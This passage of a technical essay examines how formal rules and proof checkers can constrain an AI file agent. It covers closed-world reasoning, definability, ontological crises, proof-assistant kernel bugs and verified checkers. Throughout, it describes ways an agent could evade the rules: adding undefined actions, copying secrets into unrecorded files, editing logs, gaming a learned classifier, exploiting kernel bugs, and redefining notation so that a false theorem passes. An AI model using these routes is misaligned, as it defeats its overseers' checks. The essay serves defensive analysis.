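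A rule's writers also need to say which objects "all" includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the example "He is killing all of them", said of the pigeons in a man's loft. If we fix the interpretation today, "them" means today's pigeons, not the ones that replace them tomorrow. A company makes the same choice, probably without noticing, if it lists its hosts when it writes a rule and lets "all hosts" mean that list. The rule then doesn't cover hosts added later.

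### Rules that rely on missing records

Many databases and policy languages treat missing information as negative, to avoid listing every negative fact. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives the example of a school with four teachers, a, b, c and d. The database records that a and b teach student B, but not that c or d do. Ordinary logic can't name anyone who does not teach B, because the database contains no negative facts. Under Reiter's *closed-world assumption*, any basic fact without a proof counts as false, so c and d do not teach B. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, describes the corresponding rule for logic programs, which infers "not P" when every possible proof of P fails.

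Reiter points out that treating unrecorded facts as false presumes total knowledge of the domain, which he thinks is reasonable in most applications. The assumption is much less safe when an agent can create new objects. Suppose the checker lets a file go anywhere unless the file is recorded as secret. The agent copies payroll into a new file called notes. Nobody has recorded Secret(notes), so the checker concludes that notes is not secret and lets the agent send it to mirror. If someone later records Secret(notes), the checker refuses the same request, even though nobody has withdrawn a fact or changed a rule. So a proof that relies on a missing record holds only for the records that existed when the checker tested it, and a system that stores such proofs has to test them again before reusing them.

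The same convention can be strict for one predicate and lax for another. The checker refuses when there is no record of Approved(h), because it treats h as unapproved, but permits when there is no record of Secret(f), because it treats f as not secret. The convention also covers new predicates, since a basic statement with no clauses about it is false, according to the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*. So if the company adds the predicate Confidential and a rule that confidential files must not be moved, the rule doesn't block anything until someone labels a file as confidential.

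Reiter also shows that the assumption can make a consistent database inconsistent. Suppose the agent truthfully records that draft or notes is secret, without saying which. Neither Secret(draft) nor Secret(notes) is provable, so the checker treats both as false, which contradicts the record. A consistent database stays consistent if it is *Horn*, meaning that each clause asserts at most one positive fact, which rules out such either-or records. Explicit negative clauses also make no difference to the answers in a Horn database. The agent's earlier request to assume ¬Secret(draft) would have no effect there, because the checker would already treat Secret(draft) as false.

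### Padoa's method

Padoa's method, used earlier to show that Publish has no definition in the old terms, also shows that no better rule against the leak can be written in the old vocabulary. A situation in which the agent has only published payroll is the same, in everything the old vocabulary describes, as one in which it has done nothing. In first-order logic, every sentence in the old vocabulary therefore has the same truth value in both situations, so if the leak violated a rule written in that vocabulary, doing nothing would violate it too.

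The logician Wilfrid Hodges reports in *Tarski on Padoa's method* (2007) that Padoa claimed the method works in both directions: a pair of situations like this shows that a term is undefinable, and every undefinable term has such a pair. The first claim is correct, but the second is false in general. Hodges remarks that Padoa's proof of the second is the proof of the first with a few words changed. Second-order arithmetic with a name for every number provides a counterexample. Some set of numbers is not defined by any formula, and we can add a new predicate for that set, together with a record, number by number, of whether the predicate applies. The record leaves only one possible meaning for the predicate, so no two situations can differ on it, but it still has no definition.

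Evert Beth proved in 1953 that Padoa was right for first-order logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Craig's interpolation theorem gives a neat proof. A reviewer of a first-order constraint language therefore faces two cases. Either the new predicate has a definition in the old vocabulary, which the reviewer can ask the agent to produce, or two situations exist that match in every old respect and differ on the new predicate. In the second case the old rules can't distinguish between those situations, and somebody has to decide whether the difference matters. It matters for Publish but not for Before, which is an arbitrary ordering of files. Beth's theorem fails if only finite situations count, so in a company with finitely many files the old facts might determine a predicate without any single formula defining it.

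### Default deny, rules about effects, and translation

Default deny, the refusal of any action that no rule permits, is probably the cheapest remedy to build. Security engineers like this convention because of the way mistakes come to light. If someone forgets a permission, the agent fails at its job and a user complains. If someone forgets a prohibition under default allow, the agent carries on working and nobody may notice the leak. (Nomic, a game about changing its own rules, uses default allow for whatever its rules don't regulate.)

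*Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (2026) proposes that AI agents can change the state of the system only through methods explicitly declared in an ontology, which is close to default deny. The protection depends on who may declare methods. If declaring a method also makes it available, an agent can give itself permission to publish by declaring a Publish method. In an extensible language, declaring an action and permitting it therefore need to be separate steps, and the agent should control only the declaration.

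Default deny causes delay and adds human labour because a reviewer has to assess every new tool. Reviewers with a long queue will be tempted to grant broad permissions. The convention also doesn't help them decide what to permit. Somebody still has to realise that Publish is acceptable for the lunch menu but not for payroll.

Another remedy is to write the rule about what happens to the data, whatever action caused it:

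∀f ∀h: Secret(f) ∧ Reaches(f, h) → Approved(h)

Here Reaches(f, h) means that the contents of f have become readable at h by any route. If the agent publishes payroll, the contents reach the company's web server, so the rule applies even though its author did not know about Publish. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose designs of this general kind, in which a verifier proves that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a mathematical model of the world. They point out that a world model makes it possible to verify the effects of a system's outputs, rather than only how those outputs relate to its inputs.

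Relying on a world model also has drawbacks. The checker can't infer from the word Publish that publishing a file sends it to the web server, so it needs a model of the tool. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate effects where it can't be exact. They think engineers can write such models by hand where the environment is known or controllable, as with aircraft controllers, but expect to need machine learning for systems that deal directly with people or the economy. The model's errors also accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proof relative to the model guarantees that the rule holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%.

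Padoa's method can also show that a vocabulary of effects is incomplete. The same hosts can hold the same files in two situations, even though an employee has read the payroll aloud over the phone in only one of them. A vocabulary of effects can therefore go out of date too, though usually more slowly than a list of tools, because people invent new ways to move data far more often than new kinds of places to keep it.

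The third remedy puts the work on the proposer: with each new action, the agent must supply a translation into effects or actions that the checker already knows. For Publish it could be

∀f: Publish(f) → Send(f, webserver)

This implication is enough to bring Publish under the old rule, though a full definition of Publish in terms of Send would also do so. The translation may overstate what Publish does, which would cause some unnecessary refusals, but it must not leave anything out. Requiring a translation is much less strict than requiring a definition, so an agent with a truly new tool can still comply if the old vocabulary has a word broad enough to cover what the tool does.

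Logicians study exact translations, which they call *interpretations*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to build the integers out of pairs of natural numbers, with (a, b) standing for a − b, so that every first-order statement about integers translates into one about natural numbers. It adds that real reductions of one scientific theory to another seem to be much subtler. Tools for an office agent are presumably an easier case than scientific theories.

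A false translation can look just like a true one. An agent could submit "Publish(f) implies Read(f)", which is well formed and conservative but doesn't mention the web. A proof checker can't catch the omission, because what Publish does depends on the tool's code. Somebody has to examine the tool or make the translation true by construction, which means giving the tool no network access and letting it work only through calls to Send. The agent message language CBCL gets a similar benefit by accepting only message types defined from existing ones.

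These remedies work better together. A vocabulary of effects gives the agent useful terms to translate new actions into, and default deny can block the actions that nobody has translated yet. Of the three, only default deny helps when nobody understands the new tool at all.

### Predicates computed by a trained model

A rule can also lose coverage because one of its words starts to apply to different things. The agent asked for Approved to mean "has a valid certificate", and that request could be refused. But if a trained model decides which files are secret, the files that count as secret can change without any request.

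Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications like this at Level 4 in a ranking of safety specifications that runs from Level 0, no specification, to Level 7, a complete account of everything humans might want. A Level 4 specification is a logical formula in which neural networks link some human concepts to physical states. It ranks above hand-written rules for a few tractable properties, at Level 3, and below specifications that an AI system composes from parts that humans have fully audited, at Level 5. The ranking reflects how much safety each approach would give if successfully implemented, which is a big assumption for Level 4.

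If the agent copies payroll into notes, a network that reads each file and computes Secret(f) can recognise the salaries, whereas a list has no entry for the copy. But retraining the network may change its verdict on thousands of files at once, while the rule and every stored proof stay the same. The network may also be given kinds of file that were not in its training data, such as photographs of payslips, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations. Even if the network's output tracks secrecy well on ordinary files, it can stop doing so once a capable agent searches for versions of a file that the network will pass. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

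The proofs remain correct throughout, but they have only ever established that no file the network labels secret goes to an unapproved host. The company can freeze one version of the network and treat any retraining as a change of meaning that needs approval. That would deal with the retraining problem, but not with unfamiliar files or an agent that searches for errors.

Meanings can drift even when a rule contains no neural network. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports observations from validating a platform on which several agents analysed industrial data. No mechanism ensured that the agents shared the same version of the definitions, so one agent could use version 1 of the station hierarchy while another used version 2. The agents could also refer to one place as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area", though only one of these names was in the ontology. A constraint on S1 would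 presumably miss a request about the North Machining Area. The paper gives no figures for how often agents went wrong.

### Ontological crises

Reinterpretation is most drastic when an agent replaces its whole model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc imagines an agent whose model of the world is classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The old goal may have no definite meaning in the new model, and the agent can't plan until someone or something gives the goal a meaning there.

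One option is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which don't change when its model does. De Blanc rejects this because the builders care about the world, and an agent may manipulate the inputs used to represent it. Similarly, a rule that the file agent's log must never show a secret file going to an unapproved host would still apply after any change of model, but the agent could comply by editing the log.

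De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the old goal. Both models have finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The index 0 denotes the old model and 1 the new one. The translation φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. A second map, φ⁻¹, assigns each old state a distribution over new states, though it need not be a true inverse of φ.

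A good translation should let either model do the other's work. Start from a new state, translate it into old states, predict the result of an action with the old model, and translate back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about sensor readings. De Blanc measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as one becomes a worse guide to the other. The procedure looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

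Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the two sensor terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The form above follows de Blanc's description in words.)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting points, and the table shows the best translation found. The last column applies the same translation to a ban on standing on the old third square, an example that isn't in the paper.

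| New square | Translates to | Value under the old goal | Degree to which the ban applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | old 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | old 2 (0.503) or old 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | old 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | old 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal keeps its meaning, since the new right end translates to the old right end. But the ban changes from a yes-or-no rule to a matter of degree on the new middle square, so somebody has to choose a threshold. A cautious designer would forbid any new state that might translate to a forbidden old one, which means squares 3 and 4.

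The example also favors the method, because the agent's sensors identify the two ends. De Blanc observes that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. That is a fair description of the ends, but the new middle square is translated back to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. Two other limitations matter more for constraints. The method assumes that the agent's actions and sensors stay the same, so it does not help with Publish. De Blanc leaves cases where they are replaced to other researchers. The method also uses only the structure of the models and ignores the labels on their states. If payroll and the lunch menu respond in the same way to every operation and look alike to the agent's sensors, nothing in the method favors translating payroll to payroll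 over translating it to the menu.

Later writers have mostly restated the problem or looked for conditions under which it doesn't arise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as part of a more general difficulty: an agent smaller than its world has to use several models at different levels of detail, and the better models may not include the things we value. The forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers an extreme case in which human concepts can't be faithfully translated into the system's terms, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. In that case, the system can't even follow instructions reliably, because it can't represent what they mean.

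*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that it proves are necessary and sufficient for its guarantee that a term will stay translatable. A latent variable is a quantity introduced in a model to explain observations. It is natural, roughly, if it accounts for the connections between different parts of the world and can be worked out from different parts separately. The temperature of a gas is an example, since it can be measured in either half of the container. Someone whose old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world can therefore prepare for a new theory of how those parts interact by using only terms for natural latents, though it is still hard to find out which words qualify.

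This gives some further support to rules about effects. Whether payroll's contents are on mirror shows up in several places, such as the disk, the network traffic and the screen of anyone who opens the file, so Reaches has a reasonable chance of surviving a change of model. Secret is less likely to survive one. *Constituting What Counts* argues that we should aim for a meeting point where an AI system's picture of the world stays answerable to what people care about, instead of a single correct ontology for the system to learn. Secrecy seems to need something like that. Payroll is secret only because the company decided it is, and a better model of disks and networks won't include that decision unless someone adds it.

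## How do proof assistants admit types and definitions from users they do not trust?

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions and theorems in a formal language and checks every step of their proofs. Its users constantly extend that language. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for the proof assistant Lean, has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The logic has to stay sound even if one of those contributors is careless or malicious, so designers of proof assistants have spent decades on the kind of mechanical test that Necula lacked. Their tests protect consistency and keep old conclusions in force, but they don't address coverage, because a proof assistant has no actions to govern.

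### Milner's abstract type and de Bruijn's second program

In the 1970s Robin Milner built a proof assistant called LCF and designed the programming language ML for it. An ML programmer can declare an *abstract type*, whose values only a few chosen functions can create. Milner made "theorem" an abstract type and chose the logic's rules of inference as its functions, which together are called the kernel. One rule takes the theorems "if A then B" and A, and returns the theorem B. Users can write any program around the kernel, even one full of mistakes, but only the rules can produce the theorems it returns. The system doesn't need to store proofs, because ML's type checker rules out every other source of theorems.

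The other design records each proof as a complete object that a small independent program can recheck. Proof assistants that allow this meet the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who started the Automath system in the 1960s. Anyone who distrusts the original program can write another checker. Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Necula's proof-carrying code all work this way.

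In Milner's design, a hostile proposer's code runs in the same program as the kernel, so the trusted base includes the ML compiler and whatever stops one part of a running program from overwriting another. With stored proofs, the proposer can instead submit a file for a checker on a separate machine to read.

### New constants and types in higher-order logic

Several proof assistants, including Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and HOL Light, use a higher-order logic called HOL. Every expression in HOL has a type, and "for all" can range over functions and predicates as well as objects. *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (Kunčar and Popescu, 2019) sets out HOL's two rules for extending the language.

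A user introduces a new constant c with an equation c ≡ t, where the expression t has no free variables and doesn't contain c. This definitional extension is conservative for the same reason as Cleared.

Types in HOL can also contain variables, and these variables need the same care as the stray h in the definition of Movable. Suppose the file agent defines a truth value Big as "the type α has two different members", without saying which type α is. Big is then true if α is the type of truth values, but false if α is a type with one member. HOL therefore rejects any definition whose right-hand side contains a type variable that is not in the new constant's type.

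A user introduces a new type τ by giving a predicate t on an existing type σ, with a proof that at least one member of σ satisfies t. The kernel then adds τ, a function Rep from τ to σ, a function Abs from σ to τ, and three axioms:

- t(Rep(x)), for every x in τ
- Abs(Rep(x)) = x, for every x in τ
- if t(y) then Rep(Abs(y)) = y, for every y in σ

Together they make τ a copy of the part of σ where t holds. For example, the agent could define ApprovedHost as the type of hosts for which Approved holds. The recorded fact Approved(vault) proves that this type has a member.

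HOL needs that proof because its other rules assume that no type is empty. For example, its choice operator returns a member of any type. Suppose the kernel did not require the proof, and the agent defined Spare as the type of approved hosts other than vault. The choice operator would return a member of Spare, Rep would turn it into a host, and by the first axiom that host would be approved and different from vault. The agent would have obtained a second approved host just by defining a type.

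If the proof is there, the extension is model-conservative. We can extend any model of the old vocabulary by interpreting τ as the part of σ where t holds and letting Rep map each member to itself, which leaves the meaning of every old word unchanged. This argument relies on the usual set-theoretic models of HOL, and some sentences that are true in all of those models have no proof in HOL. So it doesn't quite show that no old sentence becomes newly provable. Kunčar and Popescu later proved this by showing that all definitions can be compiled away, which turns any proof that uses them into a proof in plain HOL. Roughly, a statement about every x in τ becomes a statement about every y in σ that satisfies t.

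### A type and a constant that define each other

Isabelle/HOL adds *overloading*, which lets one constant have different definitions at different types. For example, + can mean one operation on whole numbers and another on matrices. Users declare the constant first and supply definitions later, as they create new types.

Before the 2016 release, Isabelle accepted these three steps, which Kunčar and Popescu use as their main example:

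1. Declare a constant c that can have a version at any type, and leave it undefined.
2. Define a type τ whose members are True and c_bool, where c_bool is the version of c that is a truth value. The type has a member, because True is in it.
3. Define c_bool as "τ does not have exactly one member".

Each step obeys its own rule, since the predicate for τ doesn't mention τ, and the formula for c_bool doesn't mention c. But if c_bool is true, then True is the only member of τ, so by step 3 c_bool is false. If c_bool is false, then τ has two members, True and False, so by step 3 c_bool is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, from which the file agent could prove Approved(mirror).

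The argument that definitions are conservative fails here because it requires the defined word to be new. By step 3, the definition of τ already depends on c_bool, so defining c_bool adds a claim to a language that already uses it.

Isabelle had a similar problem earlier. The 2005 release accepted two definitions, one for lists and one for pairs, that depended on each other and together gave c[x] = ¬c[x]. Steven Obua noticed that such definitions are safe only if unfolding them always terminates. Isabelle's kernel has enforced a condition like this since 2007, but at first it tracked dependencies only between constants. The loop in the three steps runs from the type τ to the constant c_bool and back, so the check did not detect it. Kunčar and Popescu found the problem in 2014.

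The repaired version of Isabelle/HOL tracks types as well as constants. It keeps a graph with an arrow from each constant or type to everything its definition mentions. It accepts a set of definitions if no two definitions of the same constant overlap and no chain of arrows goes on forever. Kunčar and Popescu proved that any set meeting both conditions is consistent. According to a description of the patch, also titled *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, little code had to change. The graph kept its structure, and its labels now distinguish types from constants. To save time, the system keeps only arrows that lead to something still open to further definition, since only those can complete a loop later.

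A company that lets its agent use a word before defining it would need a graph like this too. A reviewer who checked the three steps separately would probably approve them all.

### Inductive types and the positivity check

In HOL, every new type is part of an old one. Lean and Rocq also let users create an *inductive type* by listing its constructors, the ways of building its members. For instance, the file agent might want a type Route for the paths a file can take through the network:

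- direct(h) is a route, for any host h
- via(h, r) is a route, for any host h and any route r

The kernel adds the type, the two constructors and a *recursor*, a principle for defining functions on routes and proving facts about them. To define a function or prove a fact for every route, it is enough to do so for direct(h), and for via(h, r) given the result for r. The kernel also adds computation rules that specify what the recursor returns for each constructor. The user doesn't have to prove anything for any of this, so the kernel must determine from the form of the constructors whether the type is safe.

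A dangerous form is easy to write down. In Lean and Rocq a proposition is also a type, and its members are its proofs. Suppose the kernel accepted a type Loop with one constructor:

mk : (Loop → Approved(mirror)) → Loop

So mk takes a function from Loop to proofs of Approved(mirror) and packs it into a new member of Loop. The agent defines a function f that takes a member x of Loop, unpacks the function g inside it, and returns g(x). Since g(x) is a proof of Approved(mirror), f is also a function from Loop to such proofs, and mk can pack it. Then f(mk(f)) is a proof of Approved(mirror). The agent used no fact about mirror, so the same trick would prove any proposition, including False.

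No set can serve as Loop unless mirror really is approved. If Approved(mirror) has no proof, there are no functions from a non-empty Loop to proofs of Approved(mirror), so mk couldn't have made any of Loop's members. But if Loop is empty, there is exactly one such function, the empty function, and mk turns it into a member of Loop.

The *positivity check* prevents this by rejecting any constructor that takes a function whose input is the type being defined. Functions that return the type are allowed, so a constructor for routes may take a function from numbers to routes. Like the fast tests for conservativity, the check rejects some harmless requests. For example, if Loop's constructor took functions from Loop to a type with one member, a set with one member would satisfy the definition, but the kernel would still reject it.

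Rocq's kernel also checks that recursive functions terminate, because a function that calls itself forever could otherwise be accepted as a proof of anything. Kunčar and Popescu mention an error in that check that went unnoticed for 17 years. The error made the system inconsistent for anyone who also assumed that two propositions are equal whenever each implies the other.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

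On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

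The disproof exploited the kernel's treatment of *nested* inductive types, in which the new type appears inside another type. For example, Folder is nested if its constructor takes a list of folders, because Folder then appears inside List. Lean's kernel handles such a type by defining it together with an auxiliary type, here "list of folders", and then copying the results back.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes a check that was missing from Lean's kernel. Types like List take a parameter, in this case the type of the items, and some types take a parameter that none of their constructors use. When the kernel wrote out the auxiliary type, it dropped any unused parameter, along with the expression the user had supplied for it, and never checked that expression. An attacker could put an ill-typed expression there and go on to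 prove False. Ordinary users couldn't do this by accident, because Lean's front end checks the expression before passing the definition to the kernel. The attack needed a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

Nanoda did check that expression, but the older version had an unrelated fault. It didn't verify the name of a structure's type when an expression extracted a field from that structure. The part of the disproof that Lean's kernel never checked contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's fault had been public and fixed for about a week. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code.

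On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. The *Lean 4.32.2* release notes (Lean Language Reference, 2026), dated the same day, advise anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. De Moura stresses that the error was in the program, not in Lean's logic. The rule for nested types was sound, but the kernel didn't fully apply it.

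### The search for more bugs

The Collatz bug was one of several that people found with AI that summer. A release six days earlier had fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin discovered with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit that bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, where there are already simpler ways to cheat. The Collatz bug was more serious because it worked even when people used comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

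After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for other mistakes in the kernel. De Moura reports that it found several and that nanoda caught all of them. The search continued, and Lean's developers published a second postmortem on August 24. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more routes to a proof of False. Selsam reported all three, using OpenAI's internal models.

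One bug involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by computation. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored the positive results and chained them together. It could therefore reject a and c as unequal at first, then accept them as equal after comparing a with b and b with c. A crafted input used these changing results to build a recursor whose type and computation rule didn't match. Nanoda caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent wrote for this bug.

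The next bug led both Lean's kernel and nanoda to accept a proof of a false statement. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so users must not be able to extract data from a proof. Otherwise two equal proofs could yield 0 and 1, which would make 0 equal 1. The kernel failed to recognise certain propositions as propositions, so it allowed users to extract data from their proofs.

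The last route exploited Lean's memory management rather than its logic. Lean counts the references a program holds to each object in memory to determine when to free the object. The counter had 32 bits, so on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make it overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory and get a false proof accepted. Checkers that don't run on Lean's runtime were safe from this attack.

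The developers fixed all three and added further checks. The kernel now verifies the recursors it generates instead of assuming they are right. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) also reports that Lean now requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because older versions could produce wrong results.

The three bugs don't endanger mathematicians who check only their own work, since each needs a deliberately constructed input. The file agent's company, however, would be checking proofs from a party it doesn't trust. It is less clear how likely an agent is to attack a kernel on its own initiative. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. But Ciliberto and colleagues reported agents that cheated by changing notation, which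 required no kernel bug.

### Should the kernel construct types at all?

Two days after the fix for the Collatz bug, Lawrence Paulson, the original author of Isabelle, published *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), which argues that inductive types don't belong in the trusted part of a proof assistant. Bertrand Russell wrote that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil", and Paulson thinks this criticism applies to Lean and Rocq.

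A proof assistant can build the same types from a few basic axioms. To define Route in Isabelle, a program turns the list of constructors into an operation on sets, which takes any collection of routes and adds everything the constructors can make from it. The program then proves that there is a smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged, and uses that set for the new type. Recursive functions take longer because the program has to find an ordering in which every recursive call is on something smaller, and prove by induction that the function exists. All of this happens outside the kernel. If the program has a bug, one of its proofs fails and the user gets an error message. The program can't construct Loop because no set has the required property, so the proof that one exists will fail.

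Paulson also thinks that stored proofs are a burden with little benefit. They take up a great deal of memory. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and the checker Nanoda had just failed to catch this one.

Later evidence supports independent checkers more strongly. Nanoda caught every mistake from Selsam's first search and both exploits of the equality test, and the memory fault didn't affect it. These were tests on known bugs, so nanoda still hadn't alerted anyone to a new one. But it accepted the false proof that extracted data from a proposition. A second checker is therefore useful but far from a guarantee, particularly if it shares code with the first.

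De Moura argues for stored proofs because they let the kernel check definitions by itself, in its own process. After the Collatz bug, some people suggested restricting which programs can send definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files by hand or modify the system's memory, so the kernel has to be able to reject bad definitions without relying on other code. This seems right for AI agents, whose code should not run in the same process as the checker.

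Paulson says he does not know exactly why logics like Lean's need inductive types in the kernel. Breitner's work suggests that the reason is how computation rules are applied. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models, released in August 2026, can construct any inductive type Lean allows from five basic ones, so this kind of construction is possible in Lean too. When the kernel provides a type, it applies the type's computation rules automatically, and users can replace an expression with its computed value without citing a rule. For a constructed type, the same rules are theorems that users would have to invoke at each step.

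Rocq can translate overloading into ordinary definitions by passing the right operations as extra arguments. Kunčar and Popescu point out that HOL can't express this translation because its types can't depend on such arguments. So Isabelle had to build overloading into its trusted kernel, and overloading was the source of its contradictions.

Paulson is probably right that a smaller kernel is safer. The Collatz bug was in code that Isabelle's kernel doesn't need. Paulson recommends that anyone who cares most about soundness use HOL4 or HOL Light, whose kernels have had fewer bugs than Isabelle's. But a kernel without inductive types would still have been vulnerable to the memory fault if it ran on the same runtime.

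### Checkers with proofs of their own

Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. Mario Carneiro had been working on such a checker, lean4lean, for years, but its consistency proof didn't yet cover inductive types. In July 2026 Breitner tried something more modest, a checker that justified each of its steps in a simple version of set theory. It would have shown that a particular proof was sound without showing anything about the checker in general. It handled a good part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

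The next attempt succeeded, producing con-leche, the first checker for Lean that is written in Lean and proven consistent. De Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean's October release includes it. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using about 31% fewer machine instructions than the official kernel. Breitner reports that when Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, Lean's community turned to con-leche to check it.

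The theorem about con-leche concerns *environments*, which are complete sets of types, definitions, axioms and theorems. It states that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Each type in the environment corresponds to a set, and the type of proofs of False corresponds to the empty set, so no accepted environment contains a proof of False. The theorem covers environments that nobody has written yet, including ones designed to cause trouble. If con-leche's positivity check had a hole that let in a version of Loop for False, the theorem would be untrue, because no set fits that type. (An environment that assumes False as an axiom has no model either, so con-leche can't accept arbitrary axioms.)

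Consistency is enough to make the company's refusals stand if the company states its facts as premises of each theorem the file agent must prove. To send payroll to mirror, the agent would then have to prove that, for any types File and Host, any predicates Secret and Approved, and any payroll, vault and mirror, if payroll is secret and vault is approved, then mirror is approved. If a new type made this provable, we could apply the theorem to an example with two hosts, of which only vault is approved, and derive False. Con-leche accepts no environment with a proof of False, so the agent can't succeed this way. The argument fails if the company records its facts as axioms and lets the agent add more, because the constant free, which assumes Approved(mirror), is consistent.

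The proof about con-leche still assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Hales describes the usual choice for logics like Lean's as ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, with a hierarchy of *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinities so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction there. A more practical worry is that the official Lean kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. (How far a system can vouch for its own checker is a separate problem.)

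The proof is also about con-leche's source code rather than the compiled program that a computer runs. To reduce the risk from compiler and runtime bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still affect con-leche, and one in Rust's could affect con-ron, but de Moura considers it very unlikely that both have the same bug. A user who runs both checkers relies on that judgement and on Aeneas.

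Size is another limit. De Moura says that the current way of using external checkers doesn't scale to the largest developments, one of which already has more than 50 million lines. An agent that adds a few definitions a day to a company's constraint language won't approach that size. The company would still have to make sure that each theorem states what was intended, which neither checker can verify.

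## What must people check when an AI writes both a proof and its definitions?

Suppose the company asks the file agent to prove that its actions never expose a secret file, and leaves the agent to define "expose". The agent can define the word so that it applies to nothing. The proof is then one line long, and every checker will accept it because it is correct. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and Lean can check only whether the proof is valid.

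### A proof that 1 + 0 = 0

Lean's kernel checks a fully explicit expression that another part of Lean translates from the text people read, and users can change that translation. They can declare new notation, like the macro that turned an obligation into True in the example from Ciliberto and colleagues. They can reuse a familiar word, for instance by defining their own "prime" to mean odd and then proving that there are infinitely many primes. Or they can change a *type-class instance*. Type classes are Lean's form of overloading, and an instance records what a symbol such as + means for a particular type.

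*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example of the last method. The first line makes Lean read + between natural numbers as multiplication in that file. The second states the theorem 1 + 0 = 0, which Lean proves by computation, since 1 × 0 is 0. The file builds, the theorem uses no extra axioms, and the kernel accepts the proof again if someone replays it. Lean also prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel has made no mistake, because the expression it checked uses multiplication.

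Wiedijk (2012) named this kind of failure in *Pollack-inconsistency*. In Ken Kubota's summary, a system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read the formulas it prints. Rute's file breaks this rule because Lean reads the printed theorem as a false statement about addition once someone copies it into a fresh file. Wiedijk examined HOL Light, Isabelle and other systems for the same weakness.

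A system that reads its own output back correctly can still mislead everyone who looks at that output. For example, it could print "approved" as "blocked" and read "blocked" back as "approved".

### Four levels of checking in Lean

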